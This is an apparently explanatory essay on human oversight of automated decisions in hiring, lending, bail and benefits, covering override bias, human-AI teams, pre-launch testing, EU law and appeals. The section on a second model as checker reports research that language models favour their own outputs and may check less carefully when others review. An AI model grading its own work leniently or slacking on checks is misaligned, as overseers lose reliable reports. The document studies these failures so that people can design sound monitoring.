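Employers learn more from overrides when they compare them by group. Suppose software selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 255 of 1,000 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.85. Reviewers then approve 30 rejected applicants from group A and 3 from group B. The ratio falls to 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold that the software's own selections met. Checking the 33 overrides one at a time could miss this, because each may look generous and sensible on its own.

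*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where the law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges were more likely to override that recommendation for Black defendants with a moderate risk score than for similar white defendants.

A difference in override rates between groups doesn't prove that reviewers are biased, because the software may make more mistakes about one group. To find out why the rates differ, someone has to reread a sample of both overridden and confirmed results, preferably without knowing who belongs to which group. The employer also needs data on group membership, which raises privacy problems.

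### Whether people and AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second difference was small but statistically significant, at about 0.23 standard deviations.

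Results varied around this average. When people were better than the AI, working together tended to improve on both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. A weaker partner can help only by recognising when the stronger one is wrong. People find this hard, which is why most of the remedies above exist. The combinations also did worse on decisions than on tasks such as writing, where they showed gains. As Vicente and Matute note, the meta-analysis found no significant effect from adding explanations.

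The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. If the pattern still holds, adding a person now lowers accuracy on more tasks. But the results are averages over experiments, and many participants had no particular expertise and could not consult anything beyond the screen. Later studies of real work are more encouraging. The recruiters at Jobindex corrected part of their software's gender imbalance, and the child protection teams in *Better Together?* did well with their algorithm. Both groups could use information that the software's score did not include.

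Comparing a reviewer who uses software with the better of the two working alone is also a demanding test for compliance work. A bank that cannot legally leave loan refusals to software has to compare different ways of using its loan officers. A parole candidate may want a hearing even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate.

### A second model as the checker

A second AI model can read every case for much less than a specialist's salary. It suits checks with clear answers, such as whether a draft assessment covers every type of data in the questionnaire or whether a quotation supports the risk it accompanies. It can also apply those checks as thoroughly to the ten-thousandth case as to the first.

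The value of using a second model to check the first depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first model misses 200 of 1,000 problems, and the checker catches 80% of problems when tested by itself. If it also caught 80% of those 200, only 40 would get through. But if 120 of them can't be detected from the questionnaire that both models read, the checker can catch only the other 80 at most. At the same 80% rate, it would catch 64 of those, and 136 would get through.

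Models can also make the same mistakes when the information they need is available. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying the checker from another supplier may help less than a company hopes.

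Another drawback of using the same model for both jobs is that language models tend to favour their own output. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models scored their own summaries of news articles higher than other summaries, even when people judged the quality to be equal. Summaries are much simpler than privacy reviews, but a company that has a model check its own draft should test whether the model is too lenient.

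Adding more models might even reduce checking. If each model's instructions mention that others will also review the case, each may check less thoroughly, as people sometimes do. Letting the models discuss the case may not solve this, because they could settle on the same wrong answer.

A company could try to avoid this by making one checker solely responsible for a written list of checks. It should also give the checker separate evidence, such as the app's code, and withhold the first model's verdict. The company can then use seeded cases to measure what share of the first model's misses the checker catches, which matters more than the checker's overall recall. It also needs to retest the human reviewer after the change, because the reviewer may find two approvals on the screen even harder to contradict than one.

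### Testing oversight before launch

Ben Green proposes that agencies prove their oversight works before they adopt a system, which would make these measurements a condition of use. An agency could take old benefit claims with known correct outcomes and have caseworkers decide them with and without the software, at the caseload they would have in practice. It would set the pass mark beforehand. For instance, it could require caseworkers to catch 60% of the software's wrong refusals, and caseworkers and software together to make fewer mistakes than the existing process.

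Caseworkers will probably take more care in a trial than in routine work six months later, so the agency would have to repeat the test with seeded cases after launch. A small council may also lack enough old claims with reliable outcomes. In *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis outline, Baldini suggests using the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which organisations try out systems under an authority's supervision.

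The AI Act doesn't require this kind of proof from deployers. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) conclude that the Act only partly supports human oversight as a route to fairness. They note, among other gaps, that it has no provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last.

The EU's Platform Work Directive is more specific about how organisations must support human review. It requires platforms such as ride-hailing companies to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. A person must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The staff who oversee these systems need the authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. That last rule addresses the problem of the loan officer who expects more blame for a wrong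 override than for a wrong approval. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies assume the same about officials and guard against it with limited terms, collective decisions, duties to give reasons, and courts. Laux wants similar safeguards for people who oversee AI. In a bank, loan officers might give reasons for their decisions, rotate off the review queue every few months, and have their decisions sampled by a unit that doesn't report to the head of lending.

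Each layer of review costs money and gives people in the other layers a reason to be less careful. An officer who knows an audit unit samples refusals may leave the difficult ones to the auditors, who assume an officer has already examined them. The bank can limit this by giving each layer different evidence and a different task. For example, officers could check the applicant's documents, while auditors compare results between groups and managers are accountable for the scores on seeded cases.

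### Following outcomes by group

Someone has to monitor the final results as well as the reviewers. That person needs each group's selection rate before and after human review, a limit set in advance, and the authority to pause the system when a result crosses that limit. Without that authority, they can only document the problem. For small groups, the rates may mean little until several months of data are available.

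Selection rates don't show how many refusals were wrong. To find out, a bank can approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and track whether they repay. Suppose it lends €2,000 each to 100 such people, and 85 repay. The bank loses at most €30,000 on the other 15, and it learns that most of these refusals were mistakes. If 95% repay in one group and 75% in another, it also learns that wrongful refusals were more common in the first group. The results give its loan officers feedback they normally lack. A company can't test its decisions to block products this way, because launching a random sample of maps it believes to be dangerous would put users at risk.

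### Appeals to a different person

An appeal should go to someone who neither made nor confirmed the original decision. The radiologists who had recorded a diagnosis rarely changed it after seeing contrary advice, and a loan officer who has recorded a refusal has more reason to defend it. The new reviewer should also read the applicant's evidence before seeing the score, because otherwise the software influences the appeal the same way it influenced the first decision.

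A successful appeal can help people who never made one. If a bank reverses a refusal because the score ignored parental leave, it can search its other refusals for applicants on parental leave and reopen those cases. This takes a database query and some staff time, and it reaches people who didn't know they could complain.

The share of successful appeals is as hard to interpret as an override rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 appeal, and 25 win. To learn about the other 950, the bank can have the same appeal reviewers check a random 100 of their files. If the reviewers find that 8 of those refusals were wrong, then probably about 76 of the 950 were wrong, three times as many as the appeals uncovered.
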